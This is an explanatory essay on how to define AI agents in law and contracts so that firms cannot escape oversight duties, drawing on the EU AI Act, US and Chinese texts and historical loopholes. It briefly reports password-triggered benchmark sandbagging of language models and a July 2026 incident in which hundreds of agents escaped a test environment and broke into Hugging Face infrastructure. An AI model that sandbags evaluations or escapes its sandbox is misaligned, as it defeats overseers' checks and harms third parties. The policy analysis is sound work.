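# How to Define AI Agents in Law and Contracts So That Oversight Duties Are Hard to Escape

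## What a legal trigger is and how firms escape one

A law or contract that requires someone to supervise an AI system has to state which systems it covers. The legal trigger is the set of conditions that decide this, and the duty applies only once a product or activity meets them. Typical duties are testing a system before use, keeping records of its actions, putting a person in charge of it and reporting accidents. These duties matter especially for AI agents, which are AI models joined to software, tools and permissions that let them carry out several steps towards a goal with limited human input.

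A company facing such a duty can comply with it, or can change the product, its name or its ownership until the trigger no longer applies, while the risk that worried the lawmaker remains. The second response is called definitional gaming. It is much older than AI, and some of the best-documented cases involve vans, seeds and whales.

### Definition, threshold, exemption, duty

Most triggers impose a duty if a product meets a definition, reaches a threshold and falls under no exemption. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, works this way. Suppose a university uses an agent to read applications, look up school records and send rejections. The Act's definition covers "AI systems", roughly any machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and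 Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents fit that description.

However, most of the Act's duties apply only to systems that count as "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. Access to education is on the list, so the admissions agent qualifies. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but the university cannot plausibly claim that exemption here. The high-risk duties, including human oversight, therefore apply. If the university used the same software to book meeting rooms instead, the software would still meet the definition, but it would not be high-risk and those duties would no longer apply.

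### What an agent consists of

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. In practice, the software gives the model a task and a list of tools, reads the reply, carries out any action it calls for, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is finished. The model and the software differ in how hard they are to change.

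| Part | What it does | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text or decision at each step | Training a new one is expensive; switching to a smaller one or another supplier's is often cheap |
| Surrounding software | Runs the loop, stores memory, passes work to sub-agents | Ordinary programming |
| Tools | Connect the model to search, email, databases or payments | Quick to disconnect, but the product loses the function |
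| Permissions | Fix which accounts and data the tools can touch, and which actions wait for a person | Often a setting, which can differ for each customer |

Much of what makes an agent risky is easy for a firm to change. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) locates an agent's autonomy in its standing instructions, its permissions, the barriers around it and the code that runs the loop. By this account, a very large model that only answers with text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to alter a database has a great deal. A trigger tied to model size would catch the text generator and miss the database agent. Osmond and Jego also argue that autonomy does not come in degrees, because an agent either runs in a loop with tools or does not. That seems too strong for legal purposes. An agent that can spend ten euros and one that can spend ten million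 may run the same code, but a regulator has good reason to treat the two deployments differently.

### Certainty against reach

Drafters can define their target by its form or its function. A formal definition relies on labels, listed features or numbers that anyone can check without judging purpose or effect. Under a long-standing test in American fuel-economy law, for example, a vehicle could qualify as a light truck, and so face easier standards than a car, by meeting four of five measurements such as approach angle and ground clearance, according to the data company S&P Global. A functional definition depends on what a thing does or its economic effect, whatever its maker calls it. The US customs tariff uses one when it classifies vehicles by whether they are "principally designed for the transport of persons".

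Either kind can be over-inclusive, covering things that do not carry the risk, or under-inclusive, leaving out things that do. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) gives an example of each. In 2017 New York City created a task force on the city's "automated decision systems", and a city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. The task force spent much of its eighteen-month term on what the phrase should mean. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, had defined AI by its "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably left out systems that generate pictures and text. This gap arose because the technology changed, not because anyone was exploiting the wording.

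Narrowing a definition to the most sophisticated systems does not guarantee a better fit. O'Shaughnessy notes that the algorithm UK regulators used to derive exam grades in 2020 relied on decades-old statistical methods, yet caused a public row over bias that ended in resignations. Osmond and Jego think current definitions of agents are both overbroad and underinclusive.

With a formal definition, a company knows before launch whether it has a duty, and an inspector can check easily. But the company can also see exactly how to avoid the duty. A functional definition covers more, because it can still apply when the risk takes a new form. However, someone has to judge whether it applies, and a company acting in good faith may learn only after launch that it was covered.

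### Avoision

Legal scholars use "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the EU AI Act and sorts possible strategies into three tiers by the part of the law they target. It includes a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent, and makes economic sense, for instance by saving compliance costs.

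The scope tier covers ways of staying outside the Act altogether, either by falling outside its definitions or by keeping the system at a distance from the EU market. Seed producers in Europe once responded similarly to strict rules on crops made with recombinant DNA. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes how they turned to exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and selecting the useful mutants. These crops faced almost no regulation, although the method alters genes at random and, in Burk's view, gives more cause for concern than targeted changes do.

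In *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union later held that mutated crops do fall within the legal definition. Crops made by conventional mutation techniques with a long safety record escape the duties because the directive exempts them, so the example fits the next tier better than this one. Newer mutation techniques get no such exemption. In a functional reading that came seventeen years after the directive, the court reasoned that their risks might prove similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that excluding them would compromise the directive's objective.

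In the exemptions tier, a company accepts that the definition covers it but claims a carve-out, such as those in the AI Act for scientific research and open-source software. Japanese whaling is a parallel case. The international whaling convention lets a state permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". In 1986 Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the following season it began a research programme that killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A second programme roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales. Australia sued, and the International Court of Justice held in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) that whether killing serves research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims, and found no evidence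 that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The permits failed this test, so the programme was illegal, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* recounts.

The categories tier covers firms that stay inside the law but put themselves or their products in a less regulated class. Yew and colleagues cite Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a car-like vehicle that counted as a light truck. They attribute the classification to the spacing of its wheels, but a 2002 trade-press report quoted by the car site The Autopian attributes it to rear seats that could be removed to leave a flat floor. A Chrysler spokesman said at the time that the main advantage of the classification lay in the fuel-economy rules.

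They also say Chrysler imported vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the seats, but the documented case is Ford's. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*, the government alleged that Ford shipped cargo vans from Turkey with sham rear seats, paid the 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% duty on cargo vehicles, and removed the seats right after the vans cleared customs. Ford settled in 2024 without a finding of liability.

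These precedents do not fit the first of the three criteria well. Japan's permits turned out not to comply with the letter of the convention, and the US government treated Ford's seats as a sham. It may be unclear whether a manoeuvre is avoision or plain evasion until a court rules or the parties settle, and until then the manoeuvre works. That wait lasted some 27 years for the whaling programmes and about 11 for the last of the vans.

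The AI cases in the taxonomy are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, and they argue from analogy and from the Act's text. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Few companies have therefore had a strong reason to escape these duties yet, and there has been little chance to document new cases. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of escape methods to test a draft against, and it cannot show how often companies use them.

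### The moves to expect

Seven moves recur across the historical cases and the hypothetical ones, and a company can combine them.

- Relabel the product. A company can present a tutoring system as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Yew and colleagues see an incentive to do so, because the AI Act asks less of general-purpose models than of high-risk systems.
- Drop one feature. A conjunctive definition requires every one of several features, so removing one is enough. The EU's own data protection supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for software that coordinates several sub-agents, Osmond and Jego report. A rule built on that description would miss a single agent with the same tools and permissions.
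- Add a human. If a person receives the output and passes it on, the company can argue that the machine merely advises. Yew and colleagues call this a "human veneer". They warn that people over-rely on AI advice, so a nominal human review, one that exists on paper but does not change what the system does, leaves the harm in place.
- Stay under the number. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can train a large model and then distil it, which means teaching a smaller model to imitate it, and keep the smaller one below the line. Test scores invite the same treatment: researchers have shown that developers can tune language models to underperform on a benchmark, with a password as the switch.
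- Split the activity. In one scenario from the taxonomy, several AI models tag the speech, sound and images in a video and a simple rule-based program merges the tags into one label. The company then argues that the label is not an AI output. Two companies can divide a duty in a similar way, when a supplier states the intended use so narrowly that any customer who goes beyond it takes on the supplier's obligations.
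- Move the entity. A company can run the models abroad and send only the results to Europe. The Act's drafters foresaw this and wrote that the law should reach output intended for use in the EU. Google tried a version of the argument against an Illinois privacy law, saying that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court declined to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.
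- Classify oneself out. Under self-classification the regulated firm decides for itself whether the trigger is met. Japan issued its own research permits. A company could likewise file commercial development under research, since the AI Act's exemption does not clearly exclude it.

### When escape pays

Whether a company makes any of these moves depends on a comparison of costs. It escapes when

redesign cost + lost product value < compliance cost + expected penalty.

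Redesign cost is the engineering and legal work needed to get outside the trigger. Lost product value is what customers would no longer pay for. These are weighed against the expected penalty, which is the fine a covered company might face for falling short of the duty, multiplied by the chance of being fined. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. The Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

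Heavier fines can therefore backfire. If they fall only on companies that are covered and fail to comply, they raise the right-hand side and make escape more attractive. Yew and colleagues argue that avoision appeals to companies when high costs push them away from the duties and high penalties keep them within the letter of the law. A fine deters escape only if it also applies to failed escapes, which puts it on the left-hand side. Ford's settlement penalized a failed escape. Spread over the more than 160,000 vans that UPI (2024) reported, it comes to less than $2,300 a van, and part of it settled a separate claim about undervaluation.

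The drafter of a trigger has most influence over what escaping it would cost a firm, which is the cost of redesigning the product plus any value the product loses. Redesign cost is hard to raise for software, since most of an agent's parts can be changed with some programming or a new setting. A trigger should therefore rest on features whose removal would make the product much less valuable.

The flat-floor test for light trucks broke this rule. Removable seats cost a manufacturer little, buyers may even like them, and they have nothing to do with how much fuel a vehicle burns. In December 2025 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, proposed in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) to sort vehicles by their "attributes and capabilities" from model year 2028. S&P Global expected the proposal to turn minivans and most car-based three-row utility vehicles back into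 passenger cars, unless they qualified as trucks on other grounds. In the final version, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA also amends the classification and blames "regulatory distortions" in the old programme for design decisions that did not match demand. The agency had an interest in saying so, because it was also making the standards easier to meet, but the PT Cruiser suggests that the claim has some truth.

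For AI agents, the power to act on the outside world is a better candidate for a legal trigger than anything in the model's description. NIST limited its request to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". A company that sells a purchasing agent could escape such a trigger only by removing the agent's ability to buy things, which is what customers pay for, and this would also remove the danger of unwanted purchases. By contrast, a developer could escape a trigger that required long-term memory by switching the memory off and having the software read yesterday's notes from a file.

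How much a company loses by giving up a feature changes over time. Giving up training compute once meant giving up capability, but distillation has reduced that loss. The loss also differs between companies, and a regulator will seldom know it precisely. The feature must also be linked to the risk, because a trigger based on an unrelated feature that every product needs would be impossible to escape but would cover far too much.

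Burk doubts that regulators can ever close formal loopholes and suggests designing them deliberately, so that firms must make a useful change to avoid a rule. Patent law already does something similar. Competitors may invent around a patent, but under the doctrine of equivalents, replacing a patented element with a known substitute still infringes. Applied to AI agents, the same standard would still cover a company that merely wrapped its old model in a rule-based program, but not one that removed the agent's power to do the harm the rule targets.

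## Choosing what to regulate: the model, the deployment, the company or the action

A drafter can attach a duty to an AI model, to a deployment (an organisation's use of a particular system for a particular purpose, with given tools and permissions), to a company, or to an action such as making a payment. This choice comes before any wording because it determines who must perform the duty and how firms could avoid it.

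An incident from July 2026 shows how far an action can be removed from the model, deployment and company behind it. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the independent evaluator METR later estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

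A rule about models would have applied here only if it covered models still being tested. A rule about deployments would have missed the agents if it took effect only when a company offered a system to customers. A rule about companies would have covered OpenAI whatever it was doing with its models. Computer-crime law covers the action of breaking in, but it applies after the damage and usually depends on what a person intended.

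### The model

Regulating the model places duties on one developer instead of the thousands of firms that build on its work, and those duties can apply before anyone connects the model to a tool. This approach suits duties to test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft and warn other firms about its limits. The EU AI Act has rules of this kind for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents under EU Law* that when an agent runs on another company's model, the Act therefore regulates both the model and the agent. The model's developer has duties, as do the firms that supply and use the agent.

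A model-based trigger misses whatever those firms add. The Act only partly corrects this. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its help pages, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. That status otherwise depends mainly on training compute. But the designation is based on what the model can do with tools in general, so it doesn't show whether a particular customer has connected it to a calendar or to a payroll system. Firms can also escape a model-based trigger by using a smaller model, or several, below whatever threshold the law sets.

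### The deployment

Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is a poor guide to an agent's legal position. In their account of EU law, that position depends on the field in which the agent works, the outside actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds mainly triggers transparency and data-protection duties. The same agent can become high-risk if a firm builds it into decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk from the start.

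Logging, human oversight and limits on permissions belong at the deployment level because they depend on facts that the model's developer usually does not have. For example, the organisation running an agent can require staff approval for refunds above €200 and record who approved them. The developer cannot supervise these refunds if it does not know about them.

The weakness of regulating the deployment is that a firm can easily redescribe or change it. A firm can state a narrow purpose and let customers go further. It can also classify an email assistant when the assistant can only read messages, then a week later give it permission to send them. Osmond and Jego make a deeper objection to the AI Act's reliance on "intended purpose". They argue that an agent works out its own steps, so its developer cannot foresee them. This is a good argument against classifying agents by purpose alone,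 but a drafter can still define a deployment by what its tools and permissions allow. The operator can know this in advance even when the agent's next step is unpredictable.

Nannini and colleagues give similar advice on compliance. They hold that a provider should first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A law could require this inventory for every agent and base heavier duties on its contents. A firm's duties would then change on the day it gave an agent a new permission. This would create paperwork for a great many harmless agents, so the basic inventory would have to be short.

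Deployment-based triggers also apply to each deployment separately, so if ten thousand small firms use the same flawed agent, each deployment may look too minor to regulate. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face also fall outside these triggers unless the definition of deployment includes testing and internal use.

### The company

A company-based trigger selects organisations, usually by size, and regulates how they work. It suits duties that are not tied to a single product, such as security, internal testing, incident reporting and the treatment of staff who raise concerns. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for applying this approach to the largest AI developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with annual spending on AI research as one possible test. A company cannot escape such a trigger by relabelling a product, because the trigger does not depend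 on what the product is.

Some existing rules come close to regulating companies while appearing to regulate something else. The handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) describes the AI Act's compute threshold as a way to capture specific major AI companies. It compares the threshold to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses company revenue alongside compute.

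A company-size test misses small firms with dangerous products. Five people can rent a powerful model and connect it to a client's payment system. The test also gives a growing firm a reason to divide itself, and careless wording can make that easy. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill that would make the largest online platforms open their services to consumers' AI agents. It covers a "product, application, or service provided by an online platform that has" more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It is unclear whether the product or its provider must have that many. If it is the product, a firm could split one service into two apps with 30 million customers each, and the bill would cover neither.

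The same clause handles timing better. It applies the count to any calendar month in the preceding twelve, so a firm cannot escape by shrinking briefly before an inspection.

### The action

The last option is to regulate the action, regardless of who or what performs it. For example, a lender that rejects a loan application must give reasons, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent made the decision. This approach suits rules on liability, consent and notice to the people affected, since the harm to them is the same in each case. It also removes the incentive to redesign the technology to avoid the rule.

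Some evidence suggests that such wording lasts longer. Cavello and colleagues trace several families of AI definitions through American and international law. The OECD's definition, which describes what AI systems can produce, had to be updated after ChatGPT appeared. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 US proposal that covers automated systems based on their role in important decisions, needed no update. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because Congress never passed the proposal, so no company has had a reason to attack its wording.

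Action-based triggers have two drawbacks when applied to agents. They tend to apply late, whereas a regulator wants the agent tested before it acts. They also depend on a list of actions, and an agent can do damage in ways the list omits. A rule about "payments" might miss an agent that accepts subscription terms that lead to payments later. Firms can also get around the list by breaking an action into steps or having a person press the final button.

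Both drawbacks shrink if legal duties depend on the power to act instead of the act. "Any deployment with permission to commit its user to a payment" is a deployment-based trigger defined by an action. It applies before the first purchase, and it fits the previous section's conclusion that the power to act is hard to give up.

### Four definitions compared

Osmond and Jego reported in March 2026 that no binding legal definition of agentic AI had been widely adopted. Drafters can still borrow from several texts, four of which show different choices. Two are binding law: Article 3(1) of the AI Act and the definition of "electronic agent" in E-SIGN, the 2000 US statute on electronic signatures and contracts. The third is Warner's U.S. Senate proposal, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which would regulate "custodial user agents". The fourth is China's Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents,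 which three government bodies issued in May 2026.

| Element | EU AI Act, "AI system" | E-SIGN, "electronic agent" | AI AGENT Act draft, "custodial user agent" | China's Opinions, "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs | Computer program or other automated means | "Software-based agent" | Intelligent system |
| Absence of a human | "Varying levels of autonomy" | No individual reviews or acts at the time, in whole or in part | Not an element | Autonomous abilities |
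| Effect outside itself | Outputs that can influence surroundings | Starts an action or responds to electronic records or performances | Interacts with a large online platform provider | Interaction and execution |
| Memory or adaptation | Optional | Not an element | Not an element | Memory required |
| Permission from a user | Not an element | Not an element | Express, documented, limited in scope and revocable | Not an element |
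| Status in December 2026 | Binding | Binding | Bill in committee | Policy guidance |

The AI Act's definition is the hardest of the four to escape by removing a feature. It says a system "may exhibit adaptiveness", so a system with its memory switched off can still meet the definition. The Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". Nannini and colleagues agree, and think the word "agent" was left out deliberately, which spares legislators from updating the law whenever designs change.

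Under this position, a firm cannot plausibly claim that its product is an agent and therefore not an AI system. The position settles little else, because the high-risk categories still largely determine which rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents or their use of tools.

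E-SIGN's definition of an "electronic agent" predates modern language models but still fits an AI agent well. It covers a program that acts "in whole or in part without review or action by an individual". Because of the words "in part", one human step in a long process does not take the rest outside the definition. However, the statute uses the term to keep contracts valid, not to impose supervision. A contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Firms generally want that result, so few have tried to escape the definition.

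Warner's definition also comes with a benefit, but it adds duties. A user could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings on a large platform, and the platform would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The agent would have to avoid foreseeable harm to the user, keep real-time records and refrain from using the user's data for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, connects the proposal to a bill Warner first introduced in 2019, well before the current generation of agents.

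The draft defines artificial intelligence separately but does not use the term in its definition of a custodial user agent, so a company could not escape the duties by replacing its language model with a rule-based program. However, the definition requires the user to authorise the agent in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Because this standard of conduct is part of the definition, an agent with vague, undocumented and unlimited authority is, on a literal reading, not a custodial user agent and owes none of the duties. The requirement would do more good if it were a duty and the definition covered any software that acts on a platform for a user.

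The right of access may keep many firms inside the scheme despite this flaw, because a platform can refuse agents whose providers have not registered. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that takes over the user's own browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. Such an agent does not need the right of access, so its maker loses little by staying unregistered unless the platform can detect and block it. The bill is also too broad, because it counts a person who runs an agent purely for their own use as a provider who must register.

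Senate records show that Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A successor would need more than new wording, because Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the June draft presupposes privacy and security protections that were not yet in place.

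China's Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", as translated in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside a translation, also joins the five abilities with "and". Read strictly, the definition requires all five, so it would exclude an assistant that keeps no memory from one request to the next. The drafters probably did not intend this, since the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, gives phone assistants as an example of agent products.

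The American defence authorisation act of 2018 takes the alternative approach. Its definition of AI, reproduced by Cavello and colleagues, lists five separate descriptions, one of which names "an intelligent software agent". A system that fits any one of them is covered. Dropping a feature to escape the definition is therefore much less useful, though the list is broad enough to include much ordinary software.

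The flaw in the Chinese wording has little effect for now, because the Opinions are guidance and attach no penalty to the definition. They also do not use it to decide how strictly to treat an agent. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows that supervision is to depend on the setting and the potential impact. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and apply filing, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents are to face mainly self-assessment and industry rules. The Opinions also call for boundaries between decisions only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. The definition of "agent" therefore sets the scope of the Opinions, and the controls within that scope depend on the deployment and the action. If a later binding rule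 copied the definition and used it to trigger duties, the word "and" would affect which systems those duties covered.

Copying wording across borders carries a wider risk. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared thirteen instruments on agentic AI. According to his abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), the instruments share words such as "autonomy" and "oversight", but this shared vocabulary appears to hide sharp differences in how the rules operate.

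### What *Mind the Gap* found

Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* is the most direct attack on existing definitions. It compares eleven texts with the technical documents of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and finds four recurring errors: describing software in terms of human thought, assuming that agentic AI must be a group of agents, treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and mistaking stored text for learning. They argue that regulation therefore fails to govern the features where they think an agent's autonomy lies, such as permissions, sandboxing (the barriers around the agent) and orchestration code (the program that runs its loop).

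The survey covers less law than its title suggests. It omits E-SIGN, and only one of its eleven texts, the AI Act, is binding legislation. Most of the others are guidance or voluntary frameworks, one is an academic working paper and one is a press release from the Bank of Singapore. To represent Singapore's government, the survey uses a general AI framework from 2020, although Singapore issued one specifically for agentic AI in January 2026, about two months before the survey's date, according to HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026).

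The central claim also needs narrowing, because several definitions do mention the means by which an agent acts. According to the survey itself, the UK data regulator describes agentic AI as combining language models "with other tools", New Zealand's guidance refers to "using available tools", and the EU data protection supervisor lists databases and web search. But none of these definitions mentions how much those tools are allowed to do.

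A law can govern a mechanism that its definition leaves out. A food law can require refrigeration without defining food as refrigerated. Sandboxing and access controls are mostly safeguards, so they belong among the law's duties. Nannini and colleagues, for instance, expect the cybersecurity standard under the AI Act to deal with limits on an agent's privileges, even though the Act's definition doesn't mention them.

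Osmond and Jego's own proposal shows the danger of putting safeguards in the definition. They would define an agentic system as one that pursues goals through tools and multi-step actions while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". This definition does not mention permissions, sandboxing or orchestration code. Worse, it would arguably exclude an agent released without guardrails, which is the same mistake as in Warner's draft. Osmond and Jego's criticism is still useful to a drafter in a narrower form. Of the features they list, only permissions should decide how heavy the duties are.

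### Whether to define "agent" at all

Jonas Schuett argues in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* that existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements for a legal definition, and that policymakers should not use the term to set a law's scope. Instead, they should start with the risk they want to reduce and name its main causes. These may be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as acting on the physical environment. Rules based on technical approaches are the easiest to evade, because a developer can often switch training methods without the customer noticing, while removing an application or capability would make it a different product.

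Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley reach a similar view about robots in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020). They advise lawmakers to regulate verbs instead of nouns wherever they can, which means regulating the action. Where the law has to tell robots from other things, they prefer courts to decide case by case. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

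Nicholas Garcia's closing chapter in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues is more moderate. Garcia notes that many AI laws already depend on companion terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision", and that these terms, more than the definition of AI, often determine who is covered. In some cases they may be enough without a definition of AI. But Garcia rejects any general case against definitions, and suggests asking whether the law's aims depend on covering AI as such.

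Recent events in China lend some support to the sceptics. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable humanlike "custom agents" in their chatbots before new rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Those rules are separate from the Opinions and cover humanlike interaction, whatever a company calls the product. They changed what the companies offered without relying on a definition of "agent". The episode also shows that companies use the word loosely, for chatbot personas as well as for software that spends money.

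Some duties, however, require a defined class of agents. A rule that regulates only actions can forbid an agent to deceive a shop, but it cannot establish which programs must identify themselves. If a law requires agents to identify themselves to the websites they visit, websites cannot apply it and developers cannot build for it unless they know which programs need an identifier. A public register also needs a defined class. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reports on a Chinese standard from June 2026 that gives agents digital identities. Warner's draft would have NIST identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration.

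This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify a general definition of "AI agent". An identification duty needs to cover software that deals with others on someone's behalf without that person reviewing each step. E-SIGN came close to that in 2000 without mentioning AI. The definition can be broad because carrying an identifier takes little work, and requiring it of some simple programs does little harm. Human oversight takes much more, and a definition that broad would require it for calendar reminders. A single definition for both duties would therefore be too narrow for identification or too broad for oversight. It is better to define "agent" only for duties that must apply to a class of software, and to base the heavier duties on what a deployment has permission to do.

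### Matching each duty to a unit

A duty should fall on someone who can perform it, and a law that imposes several duties will usually need more than one unit of regulation. The choices below follow from that principle and from the escape routes above. No regulator has yet tested them together.

| Duty | Unit | Why it fits | Escape to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Model, including unreleased ones | The developer can test before others build on it | Using smaller models below the line |
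| Testing the finished agent | Deployment | Tools and permissions change what the model can do | Adding tools after the test |
| Logging | Deployment | The operator can record which tool acted on which account | Moving steps into software that keeps no records |
| Human oversight | Deployment, graded by the actions its permissions allow | The operator decides which actions wait for a person | Appointing a reviewer who approves everything |
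| Security and incident reporting | Company | It covers internal use and every product at once | Moving the work to an affiliate below the size limit |
| Registration | Company that offers agents to others | A register needs someone to answer for each entry | Driving the user's browser so that no platform asks for registration |
| Identification | Deployment, with a broad definition of software acting for someone | The other side needs to know during the exchange | Posing as the human user |
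| Liability | Action | The injury is the same whatever caused it | Blaming the software for the act |

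## Choosing between formal and functional wording

After deciding whether a duty attaches to a model, a deployment, a company or an action, a drafter still has to define that unit. Formal wording makes it clearer to firms whether the duty applies to them, but functional wording is harder to evade. American financial law has tried both, sometimes on the same institution. Its history also shows that a regulator may lack the power to close a gap that firms find in a definition, a problem drafters can easily miss.

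### How the word "and" created the nonbank bank

Since 1970, the US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 has placed any company that controls a bank under Federal Reserve supervision and barred it from most other kinds of business. For decades, such a company also could not buy a bank in another state unless that state allowed it. Retailers and stockbrokers therefore had a strong reason not to own a "bank", and Congress changed the definition of that word three times.

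| From | What counted as a bank | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company | It covered small industrial banks that the Federal Reserve saw no reason to regulate |
| 1966 | An institution taking deposits that the depositor has a legal right to withdraw on demand | It covered institutions that made no business loans |
| 1970 | An institution that takes such deposits and makes commercial loans | Dropping either activity was enough to escape |
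| 1987 | An institution with federal deposit insurance, or one that offers demand or similar accounts and makes commercial loans | Congress exempted several classes, including industrial loan companies |

The changes of 1966 and 1970 both narrowed the definition to exempt institutions that seemed harmless. *That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2011) finds evidence that Congress added the commercial-loan requirement to benefit a single firm, the Boston Safe Deposit and Trust Company, which managed trusts and investments. The Federal Reserve did not object because it expected the change to affect only that firm. Congress could have exempted the company, or trust companies like it, in a separate clause. Instead, it rewrote the general definition, so any institution that could arrange to fall outside it was exempt too.

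Few firms used this gap in the 1970s. Then interest rates rose, technology changed and insured deposits became an attractive source of money. In 1980 the conglomerate Gulf and Western got permission to buy a bank that had disposed of its commercial loans and promised to make no more. The Federal Reserve agreed in March 1981 that it no longer met the legal definition of a bank, so Gulf and Western could keep its other businesses. Sears, J.C. Penney, Merrill Lynch and Aetna also acquired "nonbank banks". The gap had existed for ten years, and its limited use in that time did not show that the wording was sound.

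*Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 441 applications for national nonbank bank charters up to May 1985. Companies filed 388 of them after March 1984, when the Federal Reserve let U.S. Trust, a New York bank group, operate a nonbank bank in Florida. Most applicants were existing bank groups, which wanted to expand across state lines. The count excludes banks with state charters, and a moratorium and a court injunction delayed many of the applications. Omarova and Tahyar put the number of nonbank banks established by 1987 at more than 200.

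GAO had expected far more firms to give up commercial loans than demand deposits, partly because taking deposits is an important part of banking. But 42% of the later applications gave up demand deposits. GAO thought one reason might be the growth of the NOW account, which a customer can use like an ordinary checking account. The bank has the right to demand notice before a withdrawal, though it hardly ever does. Because of that right, a federal appeals court held in 1984 that NOW accounts were not demand deposits. Between early 1981 and early 1985, NOW accounts grew from 10% to 26% of the combined total of the two kinds of account, which made it easier every year for a firm to give up the feature that legally made it a bank.

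GAO found that the planned nonbank banks looked much like full-service banks, so customers would hardly have noticed the difference. One application listed more than thirty services, from mortgages to Christmas club accounts.

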